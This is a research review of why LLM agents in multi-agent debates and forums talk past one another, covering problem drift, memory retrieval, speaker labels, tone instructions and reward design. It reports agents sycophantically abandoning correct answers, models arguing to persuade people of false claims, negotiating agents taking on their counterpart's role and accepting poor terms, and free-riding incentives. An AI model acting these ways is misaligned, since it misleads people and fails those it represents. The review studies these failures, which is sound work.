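Debating agents tend to agree very early. In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) had three agents with different expert personas discuss tasks for seven turns, mostly using Llama 3.1 70B, with every agent writing a message in each turn. In 99% of cases the agents first agreed within two turns, but the program kept the discussion going. Much of such a debate therefore takes place after the agents have agreed at least once.

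Becker and colleagues measure problem drift as a fall in the quality of the group's answer, not as a change of subject. They score the answer after each turn and add up the changes from turn to turn. A negative total means drift. If a translation scores 0.90, then 0.88, 0.89 and 0.85, the changes are −0.02, +0.01 and −0.04, and the total is −0.05. If a group replaces a correct multiple-choice answer with a wrong one, the total is −1.

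Between 75% and 89% of debates about writing tasks (summaries, paraphrases and translations) drifted at some point, mostly because small changes of wording added up. Only 7% to 16% of debates on reasoning and knowledge questions drifted, but those that did usually lost a correct answer. Most groups that drifted did not recover. The share that did ranged from 8.5% in translation to 45.4% on ethical questions.

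Agents can drift even while responding closely to each other, for example by politely accepting each other's changes to a good translation. Eight experts read excerpts from 170 drifting debates to identify what went wrong. They most often found a lack of progress, such as repetition or circular discussion (60 cases), followed by poor feedback (45). Poor engagement, which included disjointed contributions and minimal participation, came up in 25 cases, or 15%. The experts read only the turn in which the answer got worse and the turn before it, and they read no debates that had stayed on course, so their counts can't show whether engagement had declined.

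The agents may have repeated arguments because they couldn't see earlier turns. Becker and colleagues let each agent read only the previous turn and the solution the group had voted for, so an agent couldn't know that an argument had already come up three turns earlier.

Lai (2026) removed that limit in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* Four newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3) debated 71 motions from the world universities championship in six languages. Each debate had eight turns. Every speaker received the whole debate so far and an instruction to respond to the previous speaker.

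Lai split each speech into one to four arguments and, for each argument, used embeddings to find the most similar earlier one in the same debate. Each turn's score is the average similarity of these matches. Scores rose as the debates went on, which looks like growing repetition.

But the length of the debate biases this score, as length also biases the novelty figures from Moltbook. A speech in the second turn has about four earlier arguments to resemble, while one in the eighth has about 27, so the later speech will tend to have a closer match anyway.

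The similarity score is also a poor way to tell whether a speaker answered another or repeated an argument. People labelled 200 pairs of arguments for repetition, and their labels correlated only weakly with the score (0.195, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The most similar pairs did contain more real repetition, and an LLM judge gave somewhat lower marks to debates with higher similarity, so the score is a rough sign of a stale debate.

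Chinese debates scored about 0.05 higher than English ones with all three embedding models Lai tried. Most of the gap on the main measure disappeared when Lai translated the Chinese debates into English and rescored them, so much of it seems to come from how the embeddings represent the two languages. Whether debates in the other four languages scored above or below English depended on the embedding model.

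Telling speakers to add something new lowered similarity in every language. In a smaller test on ten motions, Lai told them to find the most important unresolved disagreement and advance the debate on it. This also lowered similarity in English and Chinese on the main measure. Asking for more engagement therefore doesn't necessarily increase repetition, but the instruction also required a new reason or example, which could explain the result.

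Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) report a much starker collapse in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*. They connected two models so that each received only the other's latest output, and let them run for 25 exchanges. In 35 of 50 conversations, the models began repeating the same or nearly the same text. One conversation started with railway stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and became a list of sentences beginning "I like to go to the local", followed by a place such as a grocery store, pharmacy or post office.

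This is weak evidence about present-day debaters. The models were base versions of Llama 2 13B and Mistral Nemo, which had not been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. They had no task and no history, so they were taking turns to continue a text. A model that continues a repetitive text tends to repeat it. Loops like these are also a different failure from parallel monologue. In the 15 conversations without a loop, the text sometimes changed abruptly to computer code or lists of numbers.

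None of these studies scores, turn by turn, how often agents address each other's points, so it remains unclear whether engagement fades as debates get longer. The more direct evidence gives little sign that it does. When Wu and colleagues had agents go through every character in a puzzle twice, accuracy didn't change by a statistically significant amount. Pitre and colleagues found the most errors in the second round, when agents first read each other's answers, and fewer after that, though fewer debates lasted that long. Recovery failures made up a larger share of the later errors, but this is partly to be expected because a group has to make a mistake before it can fail to correct it. The clearest change comes early, when agents read each other's answers and most of their disagreement disappears. If the program keeps asking for messages after that, much of what the agents can still write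 is repetition or small changes of wording.

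## The view that agents do not see or cannot sort what others said

An agent can't answer a message that isn't in its prompt. It may also fail to answer one that is there, if the text no longer shows who wrote it or if the prompt also contains an older version of the same fact. On this view, parallel monologue comes from how programs store, deliver and label messages, and agents would answer each other well enough if each received the right text at the right time.

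This would explain why the same models respond so readily to people. A person's message usually arrives in full and at once, and it comes from the only other participant. If the view is right, an agent that sees an objection should respond to it far more often than one that doesn't, which researchers can test.

### Messages that never reach the agent

On Moltbook, a reply appeared in an agent's prompt only if the agent went back to the thread, and the site's early checklist didn't include that step.

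When a team works together for weeks, its conversation grows too long to send to the model each time. Developers can cut or summarise the history, or they can use a memory system, which is software that picks out facts from messages as they arrive, stores them, and later retrieves the ones that seem relevant. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested such systems on simulated workplace chats with many participants. The best one led to correct answers on 46.0% of the questions.

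Questions failed more often because of retrieval than because of GPT-5, which answered them. Depending on the system, 41% to 79% of questions failed because the software didn't retrieve the message that held the answer. Only 7% to 24% failed after GPT-5 had received that message.

Yang, Lai and colleagues blame designs that assume a single user. When a new statement contradicts an old one, such a system tends to overwrite the old one as if it had been corrected. That works when one person changes a plan. But if, in the library example, A wants the boiler first and B then says evening opening should come first, the system would keep only B's view, and C would find no disagreement to respond to.

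A plain keyword search through the original messages scored 43.2%, higher than four of the five memory systems. All these scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that a basic retrieval system had failed to answer correctly. GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, built the memories, and a better model might lose less information.

### What happens when agents see the criticism

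Forum data can't show whether an agent saw a reply, so Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment in which they controlled what the agent saw. They used five claims on different topics and a challenge to each, all written by people. The model played the claim's author and wrote one reply, in one of ten personas that differed in traits such as confidence and deference.

The researchers varied whether the prompt contained the challenge or mentioned only that a reply existed, whether the agent was notified that another user had replied to its post, and whether an extra sentence suggested that the discussion would go back and forth. With eight combinations of these conditions, five topics, ten personas, ten samples and three temperature settings (which control how much a model's output varies), each of the four models produced 12,000 replies, for a total of 48,000.

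A program then searched the replies for repair cues, phrases such as "you're right", "I meant" and "to clarify" that often accompany a correction or concession. The table gives the percentage of replies with at least one cue, averaged over the three temperatures.

| Model | Challenge visible | Challenge hidden | Notice | No notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0% | 10.9% | 27.5% | 32.4% |
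| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.6% | 31.5% | 63.3% | 34.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 52.2% | 42.0% | 55.8% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.0% | 7.8% | 26.4% | 22.5% |

Seeing the challenge raised the rate in all four models and had the largest effect in three of them. The exception was gpt-oss-20B, where a notice added 17 points and the challenge added only 10. With Llama, a notice slightly lowered the rate. The sentence about a back-and-forth discussion changed rates by at most 7 points, but each agent still wrote only one reply, so this tested the wording rather than a longer exchange.

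A visible challenge also makes the prompt longer, and the added length could have changed the replies. To check, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,800 more replies from GPT-5.4 after replacing the challenge with a comment of the same length on the same topic that didn't dispute anything. The repair-cue rate was 7.3%, compared with 7.8% when the agent saw no text and 40.9% when it saw the real challenge. Length therefore doesn't explain the effect, but critical wording alone might, because the substitute comment contained no disagreement.

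Repair cues are a crude measure. With the challenge hidden, gpt-oss-20B still used one in 42% of its replies, although nobody had shown it a mistake to correct. Even "Sorry if I was unclear" would count as a cue. The differences between conditions are therefore more informative than the rates themselves. The program also misses agents that engage with an objection by defending their claim rather than conceding.

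A notice seems to have added nothing once GPT-5.4 could see the challenge. The model's rate was about 38% with the challenge, the notice and the extra sentence together, slightly below its average of 41% across all runs with a visible challenge.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the platform's design explains much, but not all, of the gap between Moltbook and Reddit. When the challenge was hidden and no notice was given, GPT-5.4 still used repair cues in 2.2% to 3.2% of replies, while the same method found no direct repairs on Moltbook. This remaining difference is small and could easily arise because the experiment made every agent reply.

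A bigger difficulty is that the experiment's rates can't be compared with the forums'. On Reddit, the search for cues found a direct repair by the challenged author after only 2.6% of challenges. It evidently misses most repairs there, since GPT-5.4 judged that 47.4% of a sample of 500 challenges had led to a substantive one. The experiment is good evidence that seeing an objection changes what an agent writes once it is replying, but it doesn't show how often Moltbook's agents failed to return because they hadn't seen the objection. The researchers note that fully separating the causes would require running the same models on a forum with threads like Reddit's.

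### Messages that cross

In many group procedures, all the agents write at the same time, so each one reads the others' messages a round late. By then, the others may already be changing their positions.

In *AGENTSNET*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) studied networks of agents that could message only their neighbours. In one task, every agent had to choose a group that none of its neighbours had chosen. In a run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, an agent called Samuel saw too many agents in Group 2 and proposed Group 3, then found that five others were now proposing Group 3 too. "Message lag is confusing," Samuel wrote to one of them, Tyler, who answered, "Messages definitely crossed."

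These agents were attending closely to one another, but a transcript of such an exchange can look like parallel monologue because each message responds to the situation one round earlier.

Sometimes the agents don't sort out the confusion. In another run with the same model, the agents had to form pairs. Kyle told Dorothy that it had just agreed to pair with Timothy, and in the same round Dorothy told Kyle that it would try another neighbour. Both plans fell through. Neither agent wrote to the other again, and both finished without a partner, although they could have paired with each other. Each had read the other's message and taken it seriously, but that message was out of date.

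Gemini 2.5 Pro still solved 62% of the group-choosing tasks and 75% of the pairing tasks, so agents can often cope with the delay. Messages also don't cross when agents write one at a time and read everything written before their turn, as in Lai's debates. Crossed messages can make simultaneous debates harder to follow, but they can't explain parallel monologue in general.

### Old text that competes with new

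A message that arrives on time can still have little effect because of what is already in the prompt. Most of the evidence comes from conversations between one user and one model. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks that models do well in a single request and had a simulated user reveal them one piece at a time. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will need to make 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long Jay will take, then supplies the numbers over several turns.

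All 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse this way. The paper reports an average drop of 39% in one place and a fall from 90% to 65%, a relative drop of 28%, in another. Either drop is large, and performance fell even in conversations of only two turns.

The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a complete answer too early, and then rely on that answer when new information arrived. Their best attempts were only a little worse than before, but their results varied much more from run to run. The models could evidently use the information, but not reliably.

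Agents in a group may have the same trouble. Once C has written that evening opening has to wait, that sentence appears in C's later prompts and may distract C from B's news about the grant. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) offers some support. On maths problems split up in the same way, performance partly recovered when the researchers removed the model's earlier replies from the prompt. In some of the original conversations, a detail the model had invented in one turn carried over into several later ones.

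Newer models still show some of this. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an outdated figure after a user revised a price several times. Its own earlier replies had kept the old values in the conversation. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were steadier. *TurnWise* (2026) found that GPT-5 Chat did worse in multi-turn conversations than on comparable single requests.

*ToolTurns* (2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. For every model, most of the drop came at the first follow-up and scores then roughly levelled off, so performance doesn't seem to decline steadily as the conversation gets longer. Some of the drop may come from scoring errors, because the LLM judge didn't have the evidence the agent had gathered for earlier requests and could have marked correct reuse of it as unsupported.

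Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the original finding to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them, rather than to a limit of the models. They reduced the drop considerably by adding a step that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. If they are right, the finding may carry over poorly to debates, where agents usually write complete arguments rather than fragments of a request.

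### Who said what

Standard chat formats put all the other speakers under one label. If that prevents agents from following a conversation, better labels should help. Luo and Laban (2026) tried this in *SPASM* with pairs of agents, one playing a client and the other an adviser. They kept the messages and their order the same but labelled each message "self" or "partner" from the point of view of the agent reading it.

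The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, in nine combinations. With the usual format, human reviewers found that an agent slipped into its partner's role, which is called echoing, in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the combination. They found no echoing with the new labels. However, an LLM judge still flagged it in 3% to 24% of conversations with the new labels, and for one combination it flagged more than with the usual format.

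Labels can evidently affect echoing a great deal, but an agent that keeps to its own role may still ignore everything its partner says. Luo and Laban studied only pairs of agents, so no agent faced the harder problem of telling several other speakers apart.

More capable models echo too. Shekkizhar and colleagues found echoing in 11.5% of conversations with the small Llama 3.1 8B, a lower rate than for many larger models. Reasoning models echoed in about 33% of conversations, whether they used low, medium or high effort. Agents playing customers echoed more than those playing sellers, possibly because training data contains more examples of the business's side.

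With more than two speakers, models can lose track of who said what. In *MSU-Bench* (2026), which uses audio of several people talking, choosing the wrong speaker accounted for 67% of Gemini-3-Flash's errors on the harder questions. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026), a study of memory for group conversations, lists mistaking a minority opinion for the group's conclusion as a typical error. An agent that makes this mistake would have no apparent reason to answer the minority. But text agents have an easier task than audio models because the program usually puts a name beside each message.

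Models follow group conversations fairly well when given a transcript with names. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) tested models on recordings of four-person design meetings. After each remark, a model had to identify whom the speaker was addressing and predict who would speak next. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also received the sound and video, identified the addressee 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for people. It predicted the next speaker about as well as people did, and Qwen3-14B, given only text, did better.

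The people were at some disadvantage because they weren't native English speakers and had to remember the earlier conversation, which the models could read. When Fukuda and colleagues removed the earlier remarks, Gemini's accuracy at identifying the addressee fell to 38.3%. So models can follow a group conversation to some extent, but a program that cuts the history or drops the names could easily make an agent lose track of it.

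### Agents that had the message

Structured debates are the hardest case for this explanation, because the debaters that Pitre and colleagues studied often ignored corrections that were in their prompts. They can't have ignored them because the corrections never reached them, although a model may still give its own earlier answer too much weight.

The explanation fits Moltbook better, but it doesn't account for everything that happens there. Missed replies can explain why an author doesn't return to a thread, but they can't easily explain why about 40% of the comments in Shekkizhar and Earle's sample were generic. An agent normally has the post in its prompt when it comments, though some spam programs may not. Authors also didn't take part in more of their own threads in the first four days after the checklist included an instruction to answer replies.

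Grötschla and colleagues describe a failure that occurred even though every message arrived. Four agents running on o4-mini had to choose coordinators so that every pair of connected agents included at least one coordinator. Three of them had worked out that all four agents were connected and agreed that three should coordinate. In the last round, the fourth agent, Jeremy, announced that it was the only link between the others and should coordinate alone, which contradicted what it had just read. Two agents accepted this and dropped the plan. The third, Danielle, noticed the contradiction and kept to the original plan, under which it was the one agent that didn't coordinate. Jeremy ended up as the only coordinator, so the group failed.

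One could still call this a failure to sort what others said. But if the explanation covers every case in which an agent has a message and doesn't use it, it no longer implies that better delivery or clearer labels would help.

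## The view that agents follow their instructions rather than each other

An agent's prompt contains both its own instructions and the other agents' messages, and the instructions may influence its response more. Suppose a developer writes, "You are a sceptical economist. Give your view of the plan." The agent can fully satisfy that instruction by stating a sceptical economist's view clearly, whatever the previous speaker said. Several agents with instructions like this would produce a parallel monologue just by following them.

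If this is the main cause, changing an agent's instructions should change its messages a lot, while changing what the other agents say should make little difference. In fact, both changes have a large effect.

### Two kinds of sycophancy

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with people too readily or flatters them. In a group of agents, the word can describe two habits with opposite effects. An agent may defer to its prompt, keeping to the role, tone or format in its instructions at the expense of the conversation, or it may defer to its peers, adopting another agent's view without a good reason. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word only for deference to peers, which it defines as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's assigned task. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "blind conformity"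 for cases where a minority gives up its own reasoning to join a majority.

In the library example, suppose C is instructed to defend the $60,000 limit, and B writes that a grant would pay half the boiler's cost. C could defer to its prompt and reply, "As treasurer, I must remind everyone that we have $60,000." Or it could defer to B and reply, "Great idea, let's do both," without asking whether the grant exists. If all the agents defer to their prompts, they will not respond to one another's points, but if they all defer to their peers, they will agree too fast, as happened in many of the failed debates studied by Pitre and colleagues.

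Training could cause both habits. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that follow their instructions and agree with their opinions. With a single user, these rarely conflict because both come from the same person. In a group, the instructions come from the developer and the opinions from other agents, so a model that has learned to satisfy whoever appears in its prompt has more than one party to satisfy. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't predict which party the model will favour.

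A model can even try to please someone who exists only in its prompt. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models chose which side of a question to argue before a judge. They switched sides much more often when the prompt gave the judge a persona that disagreed with their original stance.

### Friendly and hostile debaters

The best evidence that instructions strongly influence agents comes from Qian, whose debaters discussed 50 questions from international opinion surveys. For each turn, the program gave the agent a friendly instruction, a hostile one or no tone instruction. Under the friendly instruction, the agent was to look for common ground and concede points readily. Under the hostile one, it was to stress-test every position, including its own, and not to agree "merely to be agreeable". Qian fixed the tones in advance and balanced them across questions, so they didn't depend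 on how a debate was going.

After each reply, the agent reported how much it agreed with the message it was answering. The table shows how often agents in two-member debates reported strong agreement.

| Models in the committee | Friendly | Neutral | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% |
| Different models from one developer | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% |
| Models from different developers | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% |

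With three-member committees included, the range was 70.7% to 96.3% under friendly instructions and 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. Agents without a tone instruction were nearly as agreeable as the friendly ones. Debating agents also tended to converge in *The Social Laboratory* (2025), and a moderator with a consensus-building persona raised agreement further. Hostility was rather mild. Copies of the same model mostly moved from strong to qualified agreement, and only 9 of Qian's 7,797 replies reported strong disagreement.

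Agents might report disagreement without really arguing, or argue without changing their minds, so Qian examined the debates in five layers. The first layer is the agent's own label. For the second, a separate model rated the agreement in the text without seeing the label or the tone instruction. Its rating matched the agent's label in 82% to 92% of cases, so the tone instructions evidently changed what agents wrote as well as how they labelled it.

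The other three layers concern the agent's answer to the survey question. Agents in two-member debates switched options in only 4.1% to 5.2% of comparisons between consecutive turns. More than 90% of final choices matched the initial ones.

The remaining layer measures smaller changes through the probabilities that two of the models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, gave to possible answers. After a peer pushed back, the probability of the option each model already held barely changed. Qian also had each model rate its own earlier statement, once after reading the peer's argument and once after reading neutral filler of about the same length. After pushback, Qwen's most likely rating dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, while Inkling's stayed at the top of the scale in 44 of 52. So Qwen's peers had some influence, but not enough to change its choice.

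The agents' stable answers are only weak evidence that they were acting out a debate for the developer, with the tone instruction controlling what they said but not their answers. On an opinion question, an agent can consider an objection properly and keep its view without making an error. Many debaters probably also agreed from the start, judging by how often they reported strong agreement without any tone instruction. In one exchange, two agents argued over whether university is a human right after both had completely rejected the claim that university matters more for boys, so neither had any reason to change its answer.

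Agents that conceded were the exception. When an agent reported strong agreement with its peer's pushback, it switched options in 100% of cases in debates between copies of one model, 100% between models from one developer and 55% between models from different developers. In one of these debates, GPT-5.6 Terra had chosen "not a moral issue" on a question about homosexuality. Inkling argued that the survey question was really about whether same-sex relationships are acceptable. Terra accepted this and changed its choice to "morally acceptable".

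There were only 16 to 20 such turns in each type of committee. The agent also wrote its reply, label and choice together, so a strong concession and a switch may be little more than the same decision recorded twice. Still, the exchange about homosexuality shows an agent taking up a particular argument, which is hard to call a monologue.

Qian's prompts also limit what the experiment can show about monologue. Every turn, whatever its tone, came with an instruction to reply only to the incoming message, and the agents obeyed and engaged with each other. Following the prompt therefore leads to parallel monologue only if the prompt calls for a statement or lets an agent ignore the others.

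In a further test, Qian privately told one agent in a mixed pair to oppose the conclusion of the message it was answering, and left its partner's instructions unchanged. The partner's strong agreement fell from 50.0% in the ordinary debates to 6.3%, a drop of about 44 percentage points. An agent that followed only its instructions would have replied much as before. Changing an agent's own tone from friendly to hostile had a larger effect, lowering strong agreement by 61 points in the same type of pair. The partners still rarely changed their answers, switching options in 7.7% of cases compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

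### Agents with a position to defend

A tone instruction leaves an agent free to choose its side, but some prompts assign one. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, divides a debater's persona into background, personality and stance. The stance is the position the agent must defend, so it gives the agent the clearest reason to repeat itself whatever the others say.

Models can hold an assigned position firmly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models had to persuade people of claims that were sometimes false. They conceded in 8.0% of the conversations in which they argued for a falsehood, and in 1 of the 1,467 in which they argued for the truth. Almost half of the concessions came from one item, in which the model had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles daily reaches half its ten-day size on day 5, when the correct answer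 is day 9. In one experiment, models conceded in none of 702 conversations. The models were arguing with people, who may argue differently from other agents.

In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) wrote a belief into each agent's prompt, along with a score for how strongly the agent held it. One agent, told to be very open-minded, debated one to four others who believed the opposite. GPT-4o-mini gave up its belief in 0% to 3.2% of debates, Llama 3.3 70B in 8% to 18%, and Phi-4 in 15% to 47%. In a separate test, all three models changed their minds more often when told to be more open-minded, so the instruction worked, but the choice of model also mattered a great deal.

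Bilgin and colleagues note that agents trying to persuade another agent tended to stress their strongest arguments rather than engage in much back-and-forth. This resembles parallel monologue, though they don't measure how common it was. The agent under pressure was not wrong to hold firm in these debates, because it had started with the correct or better-supported belief.

Some agents lose their assigned positions even when nobody challenges them. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) gave 25 agents everyday roles, such as nurse or shop owner, and opinions spread evenly from strongly against to strongly for. The agents discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or politics for ten rounds. In a parallel run, the same agents saw only their own earlier messages.

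Fadel and colleagues measured the spread of opinions by variance, the average squared distance from the group's mean. On their scale from −1 to +1, variance is 1 if half the agents are at each extreme and 0 if they all agree. Variance fell by 44% on average among agents working alone, and by 70% to 86% in groups, depending on who could read whose messages. In 53 of 108 group runs, every agent that still took a side ended up on the same one.

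Nearly all of the loss among solo agents came between the first and second rounds. In the first round, the prompt told each agent to match the strength of its wording to its assigned opinion. After that, the prompt mentioned only the agent's initial belief and allowed that belief to change. The agents may then have drifted towards the model's own opinion, though Fadel and colleagues didn't test this. The further loss in groups came from reading the other agents' messages, and it occurred even though 13 of the 25 agents were told to favour information that supported their beliefs. The study doesn't show how those 13 behaved separately. All three models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may keep to their positions better.

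Other agents never adopt the assigned position. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) describes a constitutional debate that included a character called the Hegemon. With some models, the Hegemon agreed with everyone from the start instead of acting as an adversary, so pressure from the group can't have been the cause. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), people who discussed ethics with agents said the agents seemed to agree with every opinion, regardless of their assigned personas.

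### Agents that take on their partner's role

An agent drops its instructions most completely when it echoes, meaning that it starts doing its partner's job. Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing in more than 2,500 conversations, mostly between customers and sellers of hotel rooms, cars or supplies. Each agent had its own goals and a private description of what counted as a good deal. In one example, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

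Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and setting, and were lowest for GPT-5. Although 93% of the conversations ended in a deal, a customer's agent that acts like a seller may accept poor terms.

More explicit instructions didn't solve the problem. One version of the prompt told the customer's agent that it represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations across the prompts.

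Changing the reply format worked better. Shekkizhar and colleagues required each reply to state the agent's role before its message, and the program passed only the message to the partner. Echoing fell to 9%. They tested this format only with GPT and Claude Sonnet models because a technical problem ruled out the Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest echoing rates, so part of the difference from the main experiment comes from leaving Gemini out.

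Fadel and colleagues tried something similar by having each agent write a sentence about the concerns of its role before giving its opinion. In ordinary group discussions, a simple classifier correctly identified an agent's role from its final message 18% of the time, barely above the 16% expected by chance. With the extra sentence, accuracy rose to 74%. But the groups whose roles became easier to recognise did not clearly keep more of their differences of opinion. Restating a role apparently helps an agent keep talking like a nurse or a shop owner, but does not necessarily help it keep its position.

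Echoing is strong evidence that a partner's messages can override an agent's instructions, but it may not be a form of sycophancy. Clearer speaker labels greatly reduced echoing in most of Luo and Laban's tests, so some agents may lose track of which side they are on rather than try to please anyone.

### Agents that give up a correct answer

Yao and colleagues studied deference to peers on questions that have correct answers, using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Of the debates that began with a disagreement in which at least one agent was right, they counted as failures those that did not end with every agent right. In two-agent debates without a judge, the failure rate was 80% to 86% on common-sense questions and 55% to 63% on a harder test of general knowledge. They call these failures "disagreement collapse", but the count also includes debates that ended with the agents still disagreeing,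 so an agent that keeps a wrong answer adds to the rate even though it is not deferring to anyone.

The more direct evidence is that abandoning a correct answer went together with copying other agents. Across the common-sense debates, the rate at which agents gave up correct answers correlated at 0.902 with a sycophancy score from GPT-5-mini. But GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for agents that changed their responses to match others without independent reasoning. An agent that keeps its answer can hardly score high on that, so some of the correlation follows from how the score is defined.

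The debaters may also have been following instructions. In every round after the first, their prompt told them to use the other agents' solutions "as additional advice". An agent that then adopts a peer's answer is deferring to both the peer and the prompt, and the results can't separate the two.

Yao and colleagues also wrote eight personas, ranging from a "troublemaker" who readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" who values harmony over accuracy. These made only a modest difference to the results. Debates between two copies of Qwen scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on the common-sense questions, and did worst when both were peacemakers. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations in any setting was 5.9 percentage points. The best combinations usually mixed the two types, but with dozens to choose from, some of the best will have done well by luck. Two agents also probably agree on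 most questions before they start, so personas have little room to affect accuracy.

### When instructions prevail

Instructions seem to most strongly affect how agents talk. In Qian's debates, the tone instruction greatly changed the replies but hardly affected the answers. That instruction came with every turn, whereas the agents that echoed or drifted had received their roles in a standing instruction at the start. Agents echoed less when they stated their role in every reply, which suggests that an instruction works better when the agent has to act on it each time. However, Shekkizhar and colleagues found that reminding agents of their roles every few turns disrupted the conversation.

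A partner is more likely to sway a model when the model's instructions go against what it would otherwise say. Models almost never conceded when arguing for the truth, but sometimes did when arguing for a falsehood. Long conversations may also give the partner more influence, since echoing usually takes several turns to appear. Questions with a checkable answer may do the same, but these comparisons are only suggestive because the studies differ in many other ways. Differences between models are often larger than either effect. GPT-4o-mini hardly ever gave up an assigned belief, while Phi-4, with the same instructions, did so in almost half of some debates.

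Deference to the prompt is too simple as a general explanation of parallel monologue, because agents that ignored one another would not have reacted so strongly to forced opposition or adopted their partners' roles. It fits better where the instructions ask only for a contribution, as they often do in a forum. A direct test would give the same agents the same conversation, with some prompts asking for a view and others for an answer to the last speaker's main point. Zhang and colleagues have come closest to this test so far, by adding a hint of a back-and-forth discussion to some prompts. The hint had little effect, but it was much weaker than Qian's instruction to reply to a particular message.

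## The view that nothing rewards a reply

Qian's debaters answered one another because every prompt told them to. Without such an instruction, many agents just state their own view. One explanation is that developers trained the models to write good answers for a user and never rewarded them for improving a conversation among agents. The task may not reward improving the conversation either, if every agent gets the same score no matter who did the work.

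If this is right, agents should engage with each other more once training rewards them for it. Several groups have tried such training, and it usually makes the agents' answers more accurate. Few of these groups measured whether the agents also responded to one another more.

### Rewards that stop at the next message

Chat models learn partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. As Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *CollabLLM*, the usual methods score each response before anyone has replied to it.

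Suppose a user asks for a library budget. One response is a complete budget, and another is a question about whether the library can get outside money. The complete budget looks more helpful, so it gets the higher score, even if it is based on a wrong guess. After many comparisons like this, the model learns to guess at missing details and make each message self-contained.

The same habit can hurt a group. If C asks B about the grant, C's message contains no budget. If C concedes a point, its answer looks less sure. If C adds one line to B's plan, the message looks less complete than a full plan of C's own would. Any of these replies could improve the final decision, but only several messages later, and the score covers only the message itself.

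This would also explain why the same models respond so well to people. Training rewards a model for doing what a user asks, but "The boiler has to come first" is not a request. That leaves C with only the request in its instructions, to agree on a budget, which it can try to fulfill with another complete proposal.

In an example from Wu, Galley and colleagues, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One model wrote the code at once and added steps the user hadn't requested, such as deleting common words. Another first asked what the user wanted. An LLM judging helpfulness preferred the code. Both responses scored zero on a test of task completion, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code.

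Their solution is to score a response by what happens afterwards. Another LLM plays the user and continues the conversation several times:

reward for a response = average score of the conversations that follow from it

The conversation's score combines success at the task, an LLM's rating of how interactive the conversation was, and a penalty for length. When the simulation ran two or three turns ahead, the clarifying question scored much higher than the code.

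After training on this reward, Llama 3.1 8B asked for clarification on 53% of a separate set of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before. GPT-4o, without this training, asked 15% of the time. But the trained model answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%, so it also asked more unnecessary questions. These are old models talking to users, but the result supports the idea that scoring one message at a time discourages questions.

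### When another agent can do the work

A group's task can discourage effort as well. Suppose B and C each score 1 if the final library budget is right and 0 if it is wrong. Either of them can check whether the grant exists, which guarantees a right answer but costs the agent that checks 0.2. If neither checks, the budget is right half the time. C's average payoff is then:

| | B checks | B does not check |
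|---|---|---|
| C checks | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C does not check | 1.0 | 0.5 |

C does better by leaving the check to B if it thinks B is more than 60% likely to do it. If B reasons the same way, neither may check. Leaving shared work to others is called free-riding.

The result depends on the 0.2 that C loses by checking. For a model in training, that loss could come from a penalty on long messages or from missing a reward for other work. If C lost nothing by checking, it would have no reason to avoid it. But whenever B checks anyway, C still scores 1 for a blank message, so the shared score does little to teach C to help.

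The economist Bengt Holmström described the general problem. Help is worthwhile for the group if its total benefit exceeds what the helper gives up, but the helper loses out if its own share of the benefit is smaller than that. Malenfant (2026) turned this into a game for language models in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. An agent can answer its own question for a reward of 0.35, or skip that question and take a deduction of 0.10 to find out which of another agent's options is unsafe. It can then post a warning.

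Helping therefore reduces an agent's individual reward by 0.45. In a version with two agents, the resulting team success is worth 1.00 in total. An agent that receives half of this gains a net 0.05 by helping. An agent that receives 40% loses 0.05, although the pair still gains 0.55.

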